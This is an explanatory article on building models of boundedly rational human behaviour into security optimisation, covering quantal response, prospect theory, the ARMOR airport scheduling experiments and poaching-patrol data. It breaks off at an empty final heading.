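# Planning for people who are not perfectly rational: behavioural models inside optimisation

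## Why a planner needs a model of how people choose

Optimisation is the mathematics of finding the best option among many. Companies use it to route lorries and cut sheet metal, and the roads and metal do not react to the plan. Patrol schedules, tax rates, fines for lateness and rules for screening applicants are harder to optimise because people notice them, or feel their effects, and change their behaviour. The planner needs some prediction of that change before an algorithm can rank the options.

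The standard prediction in economics and game theory has long been that people choose whatever best serves their own aims. Since the 1950s, psychologists and economists have documented many departures from this prediction, and some of their alternative models are compact enough to use inside an optimisation algorithm.

### The planning problem

The planner is the person, agency or algorithm that moves first. The planner picks a policy x from those the budget allows, and each person who faces it then takes some action a. A behavioural model, written q(a | x, θ), gives the probability of each action under that policy. The symbol θ stands for the model's parameters, which somebody has to estimate from data. If U(x, a) is what the planner gets when people respond to x with a, the planner's task is to

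maximise over x: V(x) = Σ q(a | x, θ) · U(x, a),

where the sum runs over all the possible actions.

The policy x appears in both U and q in that expression. More inspections at a warehouse reduce what a thief can expect to steal there, which changes U. They also send some thieves to other warehouses, which changes q. An analyst who treats past behaviour as fixed leaves x out of q, and so accounts only for the first effect.

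Game theorists call this arrangement a leader-follower game, or a Stackelberg game after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg. The planner commits first, and the others respond after seeing the commitment. The planner can commit to probabilities instead of a fixed action. For example, an inspector may be at a site on 70% of days, chosen at random and kept secret, so an offender who has watched for long enough knows the odds but not whether the inspector will be there today. The attacker's expected payoff at a target is x · P + (1 − x) · R in *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games* (Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2013), which also tests several behavioural models on human players. Here x is the probability that a guard covers the target, P is the penalty for getting caught and R is the reward for getting away with it. An attacker who calculates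 this payoff for every target and chooses the target with the highest is playing a best response.

Suppose one inspector divides working time between two sites. An offence gains the offender 10 at site A and 4 at site B, or nothing if the inspector is there, and the planner loses the same amount the offender gains. If the inspector spends a share x of the time at A, an offence gains on average 10(1 − x) at A and 4x at B, since B is uninspected whenever the inspector is at A.

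A best responder chooses the site with the larger of these two numbers. Raising x lowers one and raises the other, so the inspector does best by setting them equal. Solving 10(1 − x) = 4x gives x = 5/7 and an expected loss of 2.86. That loss is the same however the offender chooses between the sites, even by tossing a coin. Robust optimisation, which limits the damage over a whole range of possible responses instead of relying on one predicted response, therefore also gives x = 5/7.

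This coincidence occurs only in zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Yang and colleagues note this and add that deployed security games have not been zero-sum. When the two sides value the targets differently, a plan that assumes the attacker responds optimally can leave the attacker with only a slight preference for the target that hurts the planner least. A small mistake by the attacker may then harm the planner badly.

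### Bounded rationality

Best response is a demanding standard for people to meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes the perfectly rational chooser as having complete information about the options, perfect foresight of their consequences and the means to solve a usually complicated optimisation problem. This is not too hard with two sites and round numbers, but it is hard when there are eight sites and the offender has to guess the odds from a few evenings of watching.

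The usual starting point for an alternative is Herbert Simon's 1955 article *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*. Simon saw no evidence that people facing choices of any complexity carry out the calculations the theory requires. He proposed instead a kind of rationality that fits the information and computing power people have, which he later called bounded rationality. In his example, a person selling a house receives offers one at a time and has to accept or refuse each before seeing the next. The seller sets an acceptable price, say $15,000, and takes the first offer that exceeds it. Simon also tried the idea on chess, where sixteen moves from a middle-game position allow roughly 10²⁴ legal variations. By looking only for a line that was clearly good enough, he cut the number worth examining to fewer than 100 in each of two positions.

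The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates descriptive theories, about what people do, from normative standards for judging their choices and from prescriptive advice. The q in the planner's problem is purely descriptive, so it isn't a criticism of how people choose. The inspector can make use of an offender's mistakes if the inspector can predict them.

Simon's rule is awkward to use for that purpose. If an offender takes the first site that looks good enough, the inspector would need to know what the offender counts as good enough and the order in which the offender looks at the sites. Many planners instead use formulas that need only payoffs, probabilities and a few parameters.

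### Quantal response

Quantal response keeps the idea that people prefer better options and drops the idea that they always find them. The probability of choosing option a is

q(a) = exp(λ · u(a)) / Σ exp(λ · u(b)),

where u(a) is the expected payoff of a to the person choosing and the sum runs over all the options b. The number λ is the rationality parameter. At λ = 0 every option is equally likely, and as λ grows towards infinity the formula turns into best response.

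With two options, the probability of choosing the better one depends only on λ and the difference in payoff. If λ is 0.5, a person picks the better option 62% of the time when it is better by 1, and 92% of the time when it is better by 5. People therefore err less often when an error would lose them more. *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2018) traces the idea to psychologists whose subjects judged which of two lights or sounds was stronger, and who erred mostly when the two were close. *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) brought the idea into game theory, where every player errs and expects the others to err as well. In a leader-follower game, only the followers need to be modelled as making errors, because the leader is the planner, who has a computer and time to use it.

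λ has units. If payoffs change from pounds to pence, λ has to fall by a factor of 100 to leave the predictions as they were, so a value from one setting means little in another until somebody has matched the scales.

In the inspector example with λ = 0.5, the offender picks A with probability 1 / (1 + exp(7x − 5)). The overall expected loss is that probability times 10(1 − x), plus the remaining probability times 4x. At x = 5/7 the offender is equally likely to go to either site. If the inspector then spends one more hundredth of the time at A, the expected loss from an offence falls by 0.10 at A and rises by 0.04 at B. With half the offences at each site, the overall expected loss falls by about 0.03. Some offences also shift to B, but at first this adds almost nothing to the loss, because an offence causes nearly the same expected loss at either site. The shift adds more as the gap between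 the sites widens, and the overall expected loss stops falling at x ≈ 0.78. There the offender picks A 39% of the time, and the overall expected loss is about 2.76.

The plan based on the behavioural model therefore leaves the inspector 0.09 better off if the offender follows quantal response. If he is a best responder instead, he goes to B every time, and the inspector loses 4 × 0.78 = 3.12, which is 0.26 more than under the 5/7 split. An inspector choosing between just these two plans would need to be about 74% confident in quantal response before the behavioural plan became the better choice. In this toy example, the possible loss from using the behavioural plan is almost three times the possible gain, though that ratio may not carry over to real problems.

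A more basic complaint about quantal response is that it may explain too much. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, proved that the equilibrium version can reproduce any pattern of behaviour in any game of the standard one-shot form if the modeller may choose the distribution of errors freely. Goeree and colleagues reply that applied work assumes errors that are independent and identically distributed across options, which already rules out a great deal, and that using one model for several experimental treatments rules out more. The reply seems right, and data could certainly refute the claim a planner makes by using the exponential formula with a single λ. But that claim depends on the assumption about errors, which analysts often adopt because it is convenient.

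### Prospect theory

In quantal response models, people see payoffs correctly on average but choose noisily. In prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced in 1979, people instead judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, often the status quo. They feel losses more keenly than gains, and they misweigh probabilities.

The formulas in common use come from Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*. An outcome z, measured from the reference point, has the value

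v(z) = z^α if z is a gain, and v(z) = −κ · (−z)^β if z is a loss,

and a probability p carries the weight

π(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

To evaluate a gamble with one possible gain and one possible loss, the person multiplies each value by its weight and adds the two products. They prefer the gamble with the highest total. The usual parameter values are α = β = 0.88, κ = 2.25, and γ = 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. Exponents below 1 mean that the second hundred dollars matters less than the first. A κ of 2.25 makes a loss count a little more than twice as much as a gain of the same size. With γ = 0.61, a 5% chance gets a weight of 0.13 and a 90% chance gets a weight of 0.71.

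These values are medians from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who each spent three one-hour sessions choosing between gambles and sure amounts. The typical student would accept an even chance of losing $100 only if the possible win was at least $202. Tversky and Kahneman called estimating such a complex model problematic and put more weight on the qualitative pattern, which 22 of the 25 students showed in full. People avoid risk when a gain is likely and seek it when a loss is likely, and both tendencies reverse at low probabilities. There is now far more evidence on loss aversion. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) pooled 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean of 1.955, with a 95% interval from 1.820 to 2.102 that excludes the familiar 2.25.

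Under prospect theory, the inspector's best plan for the same offender is very different. No outcome in the two-site case is a loss for the offender, so κ has no effect. At the 5/7 split, the chance of getting away with an offence is 29% at A and 71% at B. The offender overweights the small chance and underweights the large one, and so prefers A. The inspector can exploit this by spending more time at A, because the offender will keep going there until x reaches 0.79. The inspector's loss is about 2.1 just below that point, but jumps to nearly 3.2 just above it, because the offender switches to B.

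The table gives the inspector's expected loss for three plans and four kinds of offender.

| How the offender chooses | 5/7 of the time at A | 78% at A | Always at A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response | 2.86 | 3.12 | 4.00 |
| Quantal response, λ = 0.5 | 2.86 | 2.76 | 3.52 |
| At random (λ = 0) | 2.86 | 2.66 | 2.00 |
| Prospect theory, usual values | 2.86 | 2.20 | 4.00 |

The 78% plan looks good against three of the four models, but for conflicting reasons. Under quantal response most offences happen at B, while under prospect theory they all happen at A. An inspector who recorded where offences happened could soon tell these two models apart, but it would take much longer using only the total loss.

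### Three ways for the prediction to fail

A behavioural model can have the wrong form, have the right form but badly estimated parameters, or be accurate under the current policy but fail when the policy changes. All three are kinds of misspecification, a mismatch between the assumed model and how people really choose, but they need different remedies.

If a behavioural model has the wrong form, more data of the same kind will not fix it. In quantal response, for instance, the probability of an action depends on how good it is, not on how hard it is to find. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, give the example of an agent in a maze that prefers an orange star to a blue one. The agent heads for the blue star when the route to the orange one takes more searching to find, even though that route has not become longer. No value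 of λ can reproduce the switch, because the payoffs have not changed. Their alternative model estimates how many steps ahead each agent looks. On simulated agents in mazes, it predicted 44% of next moves, against 20% for quantal response. This test favoured the new model because the simulated agents were built to search to a limited depth. On human data, from chess games and a colour-naming task, it matched or beat quantal response.

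The payoffs in a formula can also be wrong. The National Academies' *Behavioral Economics* (2023) describes many laboratory games in which people cared about what others received, not just about their own earnings. A planner who includes only a person's own earnings in u(a) will mistake generosity for noise and estimate too low a λ. Neither formula, as it stands, accounts for how people weigh today against next month, which matters a great deal for choices like whether to exercise.

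Bad parameters are a more ordinary problem, and better data help. The inspector's 78% plan assumed λ = 0.5, but Yang and colleagues estimated 0.76 from an earlier experiment with payoffs on a scale of 1 to 10. At 0.76 the plan beats the 5/7 split by 0.04 instead of 0.09, and once λ passes about 1 it does worse than the split. Parameter errors do more harm under prospect theory because the offender's choice switches all at once. When Yang and colleagues refitted the theory to choices in their own game, they got α = 1.0 and γ = 0.6. With those values the offender chooses A until x reaches 0.82, so an inspector who trusted them might choose 0.81 and expect to lose 1.90. If the offender actually follows the usual values, he has already switched to B, and the inspector loses 3.24.

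The third kind of failure is policy dependence, where behaviour recorded under one policy may change when the policy does. Suppose the inspector has always split the time evenly between A and B, and offenders follow quantal response with λ = 0.5. The records will show 82% of offences at A. An analyst who assumes this share is fixed will send the inspector to A permanently and forecast a loss of 0.73. Offenders will then move to B, and the actual loss will be 3.52.

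A quantal response model avoids that mistake because its probabilities change with x. But its parameters may change too, which is a deeper version of the problem. The economist Robert Lucas gave the classic account in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). Governments at the time tested economic policies on large statistical models fitted to past data. Lucas argued that even a perfect description of how firms and households behaved under the old policy could mislead about the new one, because their spending and investment depend on what they expect, and what they expect depends on the policy. In the notation used here, θ is a function of x.

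His example of a tax credit for investment shows how large the error can be. If a firm believes that the credit will last for ever, machines have simply become cheaper and the firm wants a few more. If it expects the credit to vanish next year, it has a further reason to buy now, because next year the same machine will cost the full price. Standard forecasts assumed a permanent credit. Lucas worked out that the true effect of switching the credit on is larger than the standard forecast by the factor

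(1 + r + (c − s)(1 − d)) / (r + d),

where r is the cost of capital, d the yearly rate at which machines wear out, s the chance that a credit now in force survives into next year, and c the chance that an absent one appears. A permanent credit (s = 1, c = 0) gives a factor of 1, and the forecast is right. With r = 0.14 and d = 0.15, a credit that comes often and never lasts gives about 7. One that is off for five years on average and then on for a single year gives about 4.5. Lucas had assumed that firms adjust fully within a year, and he expected slower adjustment to bring the last figure down somewhat.

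A good fit to past data does not prevent this. Lucas thought the models of his day forecast the next few quarters well, but that this success had no bearing on whether they could compare policies. Evidence on how behaviour has varied with the rules would help, but he thought it usable only when people understand the rule they are living under. He concluded that policy makers who wish to forecast the response of citizens "must take the latter into their confidence."

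Lucas reasoned about people who optimise, but his argument requires only that the way people choose responds in some manner to their circumstances. Boundedly rational people may respond more slowly, and their response may be harder to work out from theory. A leader-follower game meets his condition about confidence, since the followers see the commitment before they act, and it also gives them time to study the commitment. The inspector's 78% plan works only while offenders often fail to notice that B is the better target, and a schedule that stays in force for years gives them many chances to notice.

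## Airport guards and human attackers in a laboratory game

In August 2007, Los Angeles International Airport began scheduling security staff with ARMOR, a program that solves a larger version of the inspector's two-site problem. ARMOR's random schedules are optimal only against an attacker who learns the odds and finds the best target without error. To test such schedules against people who make mistakes, the research group behind ARMOR, at the University of Southern California, wrote an online game and paid members of the public to play the attacker.

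### The game

A player of The Guards and the Treasure sees eight gates, one for each of the airport's terminals, and has to open one. Guards stand at three of the gates. For each gate, the screen shows the probability that it is guarded, the points the player wins if it is unguarded or loses if it is guarded, and the guards' own gains and losses. Rewards run from 1 to 10 and penalties from −1 to −10. On the sample screen in Yang and colleagues' paper, gate 1 has a guard with probability 0.59, a reward of 8 and a penalty of −3, so opening it earns 0.41 × 8 − 0.59 × 3 = 1.51 points on average.

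There are 56 ways to place three guards at eight gates. But the planner's payoff depends only on whether a guard is at the gate the player opens, so a schedule only needs to specify eight coverage probabilities, which add up to 3. The researchers call a full set of rewards and penalties a payoff structure. To compare planning methods, they used each method to compute a schedule for the same payoff structure, showed the schedules to players, and averaged the planner's expected payoff over the gates those players opened.

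The players came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for small sums. In Yang and colleagues' main experiment, each player received 50 cents plus a bonus of one cent per point, which averaged $1.45 over 40 games. Players saw no results until the end. Later experiments had a higher base payment and excluded anyone who gave a wrong answer in two games with an obviously best gate.

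### Perfect attackers and nearly perfect ones

ARMOR ran on an algorithm named DOBSS (Decomposed Optimal Bayesian Stackelberg Solver), which assumes that the attacker plays a best response. DOBSS gives each gate a variable that is 1 if the attacker opens it and 0 if not, and its constraints allow a 1 only at a gate where the attacker's expected payoff is highest. The rest of the problem can be written with linear formulas, so the whole is a mixed-integer linear program, which standard software can solve.

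When several gates tie for the attacker's highest expected payoff, DOBSS assumes that the attacker opens the one that is best for the planner. The optimisation produces such ties because the planner gives every other gate just enough cover to stop the attacker preferring it, and puts the remaining guards where it expects the attack.

In one of Yang and colleagues' payoff structures, the DOBSS schedule made all eight gates worth between 1.60 and 1.71 points to the attacker, a tie apart from rounding. The planner would gain 2.7 points on average from an attack on gate 6, and DOBSS assumed the attacker would choose that gate. Only 23% of players did. The largest group, 36%, chose gate 8, which offered just 2 points but was guarded only 7% of the time. The planner lost 4.0 points on average from each of those attacks. Averaged over all players' choices, the planner lost about 1.6 points per game.

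Pita, Jain and colleagues (2010), in *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games*, had already made two allowances for human attackers in an algorithm they named COBRA. One is for anchoring. People who know little tend to treat all possibilities as equally likely, and they move only part of the way from there as they learn more. In COBRA, an attacker who faces coverage x perceives

α · 3/8 + (1 − α) · x,

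since 3/8 is every gate's coverage if the guards pick their positions at random. With α = 0.15, a true 0.59 looks like 0.56. The other allowance is for small errors. COBRA supposes that the attacker may open any gate whose perceived payoff is within a margin ε of the best, and it picks the schedule with the least bad outcome for the planner among those gates. In an earlier version of the game, with pirates guarding doors, 218 people played 2,960 games, and COBRA earned the planner significantly more than DOBSS.

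COBRA's weakness is its sharp cutoff at ε. In another of Yang and colleagues' payoff structures, gate 6 offered a reward of 1 and a penalty of −10. By COBRA's formula, it was worth about 3.1 points less than the best gate, just outside the margin of 2.9, so COBRA left it unguarded. Attacking it was therefore certain to earn a player 1 point, and 14% of players did so, with the planner losing 6 points each time.

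### Prospect theory and quantal response inside the optimiser

Yang and colleagues replaced the attacker's expected payoff in DOBSS with the value that prospect theory assigns to each gate. Rewards and penalties are fixed numbers, so the theory's treatment of gains and losses only changes the inputs. Its treatment of probability is harder to include, because the weight people give to a probability follows a curve, and here the probability is the coverage that the planner is choosing. Yang and colleagues approximated the curve with five straight pieces, which differ from it by at most 0.03, and added 0–1 variables that make the pieces fill in order. The result is still a mixed-integer linear program.

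Under quantal response every gate gets some share of the attacks, so the planner has to maximise a sum over all eight gates. As coverage at one gate rises, its share follows an S-shaped curve. The share hardly changes while the gate still draws almost every attack, then falls fast, then flattens out near zero. A sum of such curves can have several peaks, which makes the problem non-convex. A schedule halfway between two good ones may be worse than either, and a program that accepts only improvements may stop at a peak that isn't the highest.

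The BRQR algorithm (Best Response to Quantal Response) therefore runs a local search from 300 random starting schedules and keeps the best result, which may not be the best possible schedule. The risk of missing the best one may be small in practice. On a related problem with 16 targets, *Beyond Best Response* (Rahman, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) used 50 random starts, and repeated runs agreed on the best value to within 0.01 points.

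*Improved Computational Models of Human Behavior in Security Games* (Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2011) introduced BRQR and tested it with 40 players. The larger study that followed used seven payoff structures and at least 80 players for each schedule. With λ = 0.76, BRQR outperformed DOBSS in six of the seven structures, COBRA in five, and the basic prospect theory planner with the usual parameter values in all seven, each at the 10% significance level.

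The table shows five methods in the payoff structure where DOBSS did badly. Maximin is the purest form of robust optimisation. Like the inspector's 5/7 split, it equalises the planner's payoffs, in this case across all the gates. The last column is calculated from the schedules and choices that Yang and colleagues published.

| Method | Coverage of gate 8 | Players who opened gate 8 | Planner's average payoff |
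|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 32% | 0% | −0.6 |
| DOBSS | 7% | 36% | −1.6 |
| COBRA | 11% | 20% | −0.4 |
| Prospect theory | 28% | 2% | −0.8 |
| BRQR | 18% | 6% | 0.2 |

BRQR lowered coverage at gates 4 and 6 enough to draw 63% of players there, but kept it high enough that the planner still gained on average from their attacks. DOBSS and the prospect theory planner each optimise the schedule against a single predicted gate. Across all seven structures, best response mispredicted the gate for 67% of players, and prospect theory for 71%. Quantal response is no better at predicting a single gate, because its most likely gate is always the best-response gate, but it also predicts roughly how the other players will spread out.

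Players also chose the least-guarded gate more often than expected payoffs could explain. Yang and colleagues added a term for this preference to the quantal response model, and its fitted value roughly doubled the odds of a player opening that gate. The added term helped the planner significantly in the two new payoff structures where the least-guarded gate carried a heavy loss, but made little difference in two where it did not.

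### MATCH and robust optimisation

Security forces have little data on the people who might attack them. Pita, John and colleagues, in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games* (2012), argued that they would do better not to model attackers at all. Their algorithm, MATCH, starts from the attacker's best gate, as DOBSS does, and adds a constraint for each of the others:

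planner's extra loss if the attacker opens that gate instead ≤ β × what the attacker gives up by doing so.

With β = 1, the value used in all the tests, an attacker's half-point mistake can leave the planner at most half a point worse off than expected. A very large β removes this protection and gives the DOBSS solution, while β = 0 gives the same worst-case guarantee as maximin. MATCH's protection weakens gradually instead of stopping at a cutoff like COBRA's. MATCH also runs orders of magnitude faster than BRQR because its constraints are linear.

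MATCH still relies on an assumption about attackers' psychology. It lets the planner lose more at gates that are worse for the attacker, which is sensible only if attackers open those gates less often. This is a much weaker assumption than that attackers' choices follow an exponential formula with a particular λ.

The test was far larger than earlier ones, with 363 people, 8,823 games and 100 new payoff structures in addition to four old ones. In the new structures, MATCH did significantly better than BRQR in 42 and significantly worse in 6, with no significant difference in the other 52. The players' choices differed significantly from the predictions of quantal response in 83 of the 100 structures.

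BRQR may have lost because its λ was wrong. To check this, Pita and colleagues took 15 of the 42 payoff structures that MATCH had already won, estimated λ separately for each, and had 41 people play them. MATCH won 8, and the other 7 were undecided. Using only structures that MATCH had already won biases the rerun against BRQR. On the other hand, BRQR had a separate λ for each structure, which is more help than a real planner could expect, and its predictions still failed the test of fit in all 15.

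The new estimates of λ ranged from 0.01 to 1.39. The people and stakes were similar, so a hundredfold difference in λ between structures is hard to explain. They were more likely weighing something other than expected payoff.

### Subjective utility quantal response

Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games* (2013), kept the exponential formula and replaced the expected payoff with a weighted sum of three numbers on the player's screen:

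û = w₁ · coverage + w₂ · reward + w₃ · penalty.

The model is called SUQR, for subjective utility quantal response. The SU-BRQR algorithm plans against it, using the same kind of local search as BRQR. In SUQR, λ is set to 1 because the weights already carry the scale, and the weights were fitted to the choices of 33 people in ten games. The fitting objective has only one peak, so the fitting doesn't need random restarts. The fitted weights were −9.85 for coverage, 0.37 for reward and 0.15 for penalty.

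With these weights, raising a gate's coverage by ten percentage points cuts the odds that a player opens it by 63%. The reward would have to rise by 2.7 points to offset that. Making the penalty one point milder raises the odds by only 16%.

Suppose gate 1 from the sample screen has a single competitor, gate 2, with coverage 0.30, reward 4 and penalty −5. The expected payoffs are 1.51 and 1.30. Quantal response at λ = 0.76 turns that gap of 0.21 into a 54% share for gate 1. SUQR gives

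gate 1: −9.85 × 0.59 + 0.37 × 8 + 0.15 × (−3) = −3.30

gate 2: −9.85 × 0.30 + 0.37 × 4 + 0.15 × (−5) = −2.23

and a share for gate 1 of only 25%. The two models would even send guards in opposite directions. If the planner wanted to split the attacks evenly while leaving gate 2 alone, quantal response calls for raising coverage at gate 1 to 0.61, and SUQR calls for lowering it to 0.48.

SUQR is odd as a theory of sensible choice because an extra point of reward counts the same at any level of coverage. For a sensible attacker, the reward at a gate should matter less as a guard becomes more likely, and not at all when a guard is certain to be there. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that people may be using a simple heuristic, and point to work in other fields where plain sums of features predicted well.

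SUQR did improve the predictions. On 100 of the payoff structures from the MATCH study, it passed the test of fit in 51%, against 8% for quantal response with λ = 0.76. Adding two weights for the guards' own gains and losses lowered SUQR's figure to 44%. The comparison with quantal response somewhat favours SUQR, because SUQR's weights came from the MATCH study's data, while the λ came from an older experiment. But this can't fully explain the gap, because quantal response had still done poorly with a separately fitted λ.

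SUQR still failed in about half the structures, and the DOBSS schedule described earlier suggests one reason. Quantal response predicts that each of the tied gates gets about an eighth of the attacks, whatever λ is. SUQR predicts 46% for the barely guarded gate 8, which 36% of players opened, so it captures the main surprise. But it predicts only 2% for gate 6, which had high coverage, a reward of 7 and a mild penalty, and which 23% of players opened. Perhaps some players look for safety and others for a good reward with a mild penalty, and a single set of weights averages the two groups. Nguyen and colleagues modelled the population as a whole because they had too little data on each player.

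### SU-BRQR against MATCH

In the new study, 547 people played 11,102 games. For the main comparison, Nguyen and colleagues picked 22 payoff structures, including 11 where the competing schedules differed most. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how often the choice of method would matter in typical games. The table counts a structure as won or lost only if the difference was significant at the 5% level.

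| Players and game | Opponent of SU-BRQR | Won | Drew | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online players, 8 gates | MATCH | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Online players, 8 gates | MATCH with SUQR's utility | 8 | 12 | 2 |
| Online players, 8 gates | MATCH with a tuned β | 8 | 12 | 2 |
| Online players, 8 gates | MATCH with both | 5 | 14 | 3 |
| Intelligence experts, 8 gates | DOBSS | 19 | 3 | 0 |
| Intelligence experts, 8 gates | MATCH | 6 | 13 | 3 |
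| Online players, 24 gates, old weights | MATCH | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| Online players, 24 gates, new weights | MATCH | 11 | 10 | 1 |

The result against the original MATCH is clear and reverses the previous year's finding. The difference came from changing what the model assumes people look at. The margin of 5 to 3 over the best version of MATCH is much weaker evidence, since eight tosses of a fair coin give five or more heads 36% of the time. That version also relied heavily on SUQR. It used SUQR's utility to measure the attacker's mistakes, and Nguyen and colleagues chose its β by simulating attackers who follow SUQR. So the experiments show that a good behavioural model is worth having, but they don't settle whether to plan directly against its predictions or to put it inside a robust method.

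The experts were 27 current or former members of an elite Israeli intelligence unit, who stood in for more capable attackers. They were slightly closer to best response than the online players, with a λ of 0.91 against 0.77, but still far from perfect. The DOBSS schedules did worse than SU-BRQR's in all 22 structures. SU-BRQR did not clearly beat MATCH. It had the higher average in 11 of the 22 structures, and its 6 wins to 3 could easily be due to chance. SU-BRQR used weights from the online players. Weights fitted to the experts' own choices put about twice as much emphasis on penalties, relative to coverage, but Nguyen and colleagues had too little access to the experts to test a schedule built on them.

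They ran that kind of test in a larger game with 24 gates and 9 guards. The form of the model carried over, but the old weights worked less well. After refitting on 388 choices from the larger game, the weight on coverage went from −9.85 to −15.29 and SU-BRQR's lead widened. Average coverage was still three guards for every eight gates, so people facing more gates seem to have given coverage more weight.

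### What printed probabilities leave out

Real attackers are not shown an exact coverage figure such as 0.59. Some watch a site for weeks and others act on very little, as Pita and colleagues noted in the COBRA study, where they varied how much players could observe. *Toward Addressing Human Behavior with Observational Uncertainty in Security Games* (Pita, Yang and colleagues, 2011) addresses the same problem. This uncertainty matters a great deal for SUQR, because the model puts its largest weight on coverage, the number a real attacker would be least sure of. People who have to guess the coverage from a few visits may misjudge it, or may give it less weight than players who see the exact number.

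Players also had to open one of the gates, so the game can show how guards shift attacks between gates, but not whether more guards would lead some attackers not to attack at all. A player caught by a guard loses a few cents rather than going to prison. The planner also knows exactly what each gate is worth to the player, because the experimenters set those values.

Yang and colleagues accept that laboratory conditions and players differ from real ones. They suggest that a deployed system could start with cautious settings, close to the best-response solution, and adjust them as evidence comes in. The adjustment would be slow at an airport, where attacks are very rare. Nguyen and colleagues name fare evasion and forest protection as areas that could supply far more data.

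### Learning from mistakes

A planner who doesn't know what attackers value can try to infer it from their choices, and the attackers' mistakes help. If an attacker who always makes the best response opens gate 1, the planner learns only that gate 1 is worth more than gate 2. The planner can also work out the size of the gap when quantal responders split 54 to 46 between the gates. The estimate is ln(0.54/0.46) / 0.76 = 0.21 points, which matches the true gap.

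Wu, Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games*, turned this observation into theorems. If the planner has m basic actions and can see the exact share of followers who choose each option, then m well-chosen policies are enough to recover every difference in the followers' payoffs, however many options they have. If the planner sees only individual choices, the number needed grows in proportion to

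m · log(mn/δ) / (ρ · ε²),

where n is the number of options, ε the error allowed (in units that depend on λ), δ the accepted chance of missing that target, and ρ the smallest probability with which followers choose any option. Earlier methods, which learned from best responses, could need exponentially many observations in the worst case.

The extra information can change the planner's decision. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a follower gets 0.9 from option A and 1 from option B, whatever the planner does. If the follower chooses A, the planner gets 100 under the first policy and −99 under the second. If the follower chooses B, the planner gets 0.9 under the first and 1.1 under the second. A best responder always chooses B, so the second policy looks better by 0.2. With quantal response at λ = 8, a typical value in their simulations, followers choose A 31% of the time, which makes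 the first policy worth about 32 and the second about −30. A planner who had seen only best responses could not know that A was worth almost as much to the follower as B.

The method works less well as followers become more rational, because ρ shrinks and the planner may have to wait a very long time to see the rarest choice. Wu and colleagues tested it only on simulated games, some with ten million responses. The planner must also assume the right behavioural model. If attackers follow SUQR and split 25 to 75 between gates 1 and 2, a planner who interprets this as quantal response will conclude that gate 1 is worth 1.4 points less to the attackers than gate 2, when it is actually worth 0.21 points more.

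### Planning with the wrong model

Rahman and colleagues asked how much a planner loses by planning against quantal response when attackers choose in some other way. Their planner hides decoys in a computer network, and the attacker picks a machine to break into. They show that most of the difference between quantal response and best-response planning comes from ties, which a best-response plan expects the attacker to settle in the planner's favour. Attackers with a little noise in their choices split evenly among exact ties, so the plan overstates its own value by

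(planner's payoff at the best tied target) − (average payoff over all tied targets).

The guards game shows the same effect with real people. For the payoff structure from the table, DOBSS predicted a gain of 2.7 points, and an even split of attacks across the eight tied gates would have produced a loss of 0.8. The actual loss was twice that, because many players preferred the least-guarded of the tied gates.

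Rahman and colleagues simulated 144 combinations of network, assumed λ and true λ, with both values ranging from 0.5 to 50. The quantal response plan beat the best-response plan every time. In the 36 combinations they print in full, its loss was lower by 0.03 to 0.49 points out of about 77, or less than 1%. Their headline gains of 46% to 175% come from separate runs with rebuilt payoffs.

They also held one plan fixed, at λ = 2, and tried it on 18 kinds of attacker, most of whom did not follow quantal response at that λ. It won against 12, practically tied with 2, and lost to the other 4 by 0.12 to 0.24 points. Those 4 aimed at a single best target, either always or whenever they were not choosing at random. The largest gain, 1.08 points, came against an attacker who resolves near-ties in the way that hurts the planner most. No people took part, and the rationality values came from laboratory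 studies like those above.

The planner seems to risk less for this protection than the inspector did with two sites, where the possible loss from the behavioural plan was almost three times the possible gain. The inspector's game was zero-sum, so the tied sites were equally bad for the planner and the best-response plan had no hidden weakness to protect against. At the airport gates and in the computer networks, targets that are equally attractive to the attacker can have very different consequences for the planner.

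## Ranger patrols and poachers in national parks

National parks have the data that airports lack. Between 2003 and 2015, rangers in Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda recorded the carcasses, campsites and snares (wire loops that poachers hide to catch animals) they found on patrol. The guards game recorded which gate each player picked, but nobody watches poachers pick a spot, so the planner has to infer their choices from what the rangers happened to find.

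### What the records leave out

Researchers divide a park into cells of one square kilometre, 2,522 of them in Uganda's Queen Elizabeth National Park. For each cell, they add up how far rangers walked there in each period of a few months and note whether the rangers found any sign of poaching. A find is firm evidence, but an empty record may mean either that no poacher came or that the rangers walked past a well-hidden snare. Many cells have no record because no ranger went there. *AI for Social Impact* (Perrault, Fang and colleagues, 2020) reports that 60 rangers at one time patrolled the almost 4,000 square kilometres of Murchison Falls, another Ugandan park.

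Rangers also rarely find evidence of poaching. *Stay Ahead of Poachers* (Xu, Gholami and colleagues, 2019) uses six years of data from each of three parks. The share of positive records was 14.3% in Murchison Falls, 4.7% in Queen Elizabeth, and 0.36% in Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia, where rangers ride motorbikes and have less chance to look around. A model that predicted no poaching anywhere in Srepok would be right more than 99.6% of the time but useless for planning patrols.

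If rangers find snares in 5% of the cells they visit, poachers may be using 5% of the cells and the rangers missing nothing, or poachers may be using half the cells and the rangers detecting them in only one in ten of those. The planner cannot tell which from the 5% alone. Rangers find more where they walk more, which helps, but only if the planner can distinguish better searching from a change in what the poachers do.

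### Attackers who remember what worked

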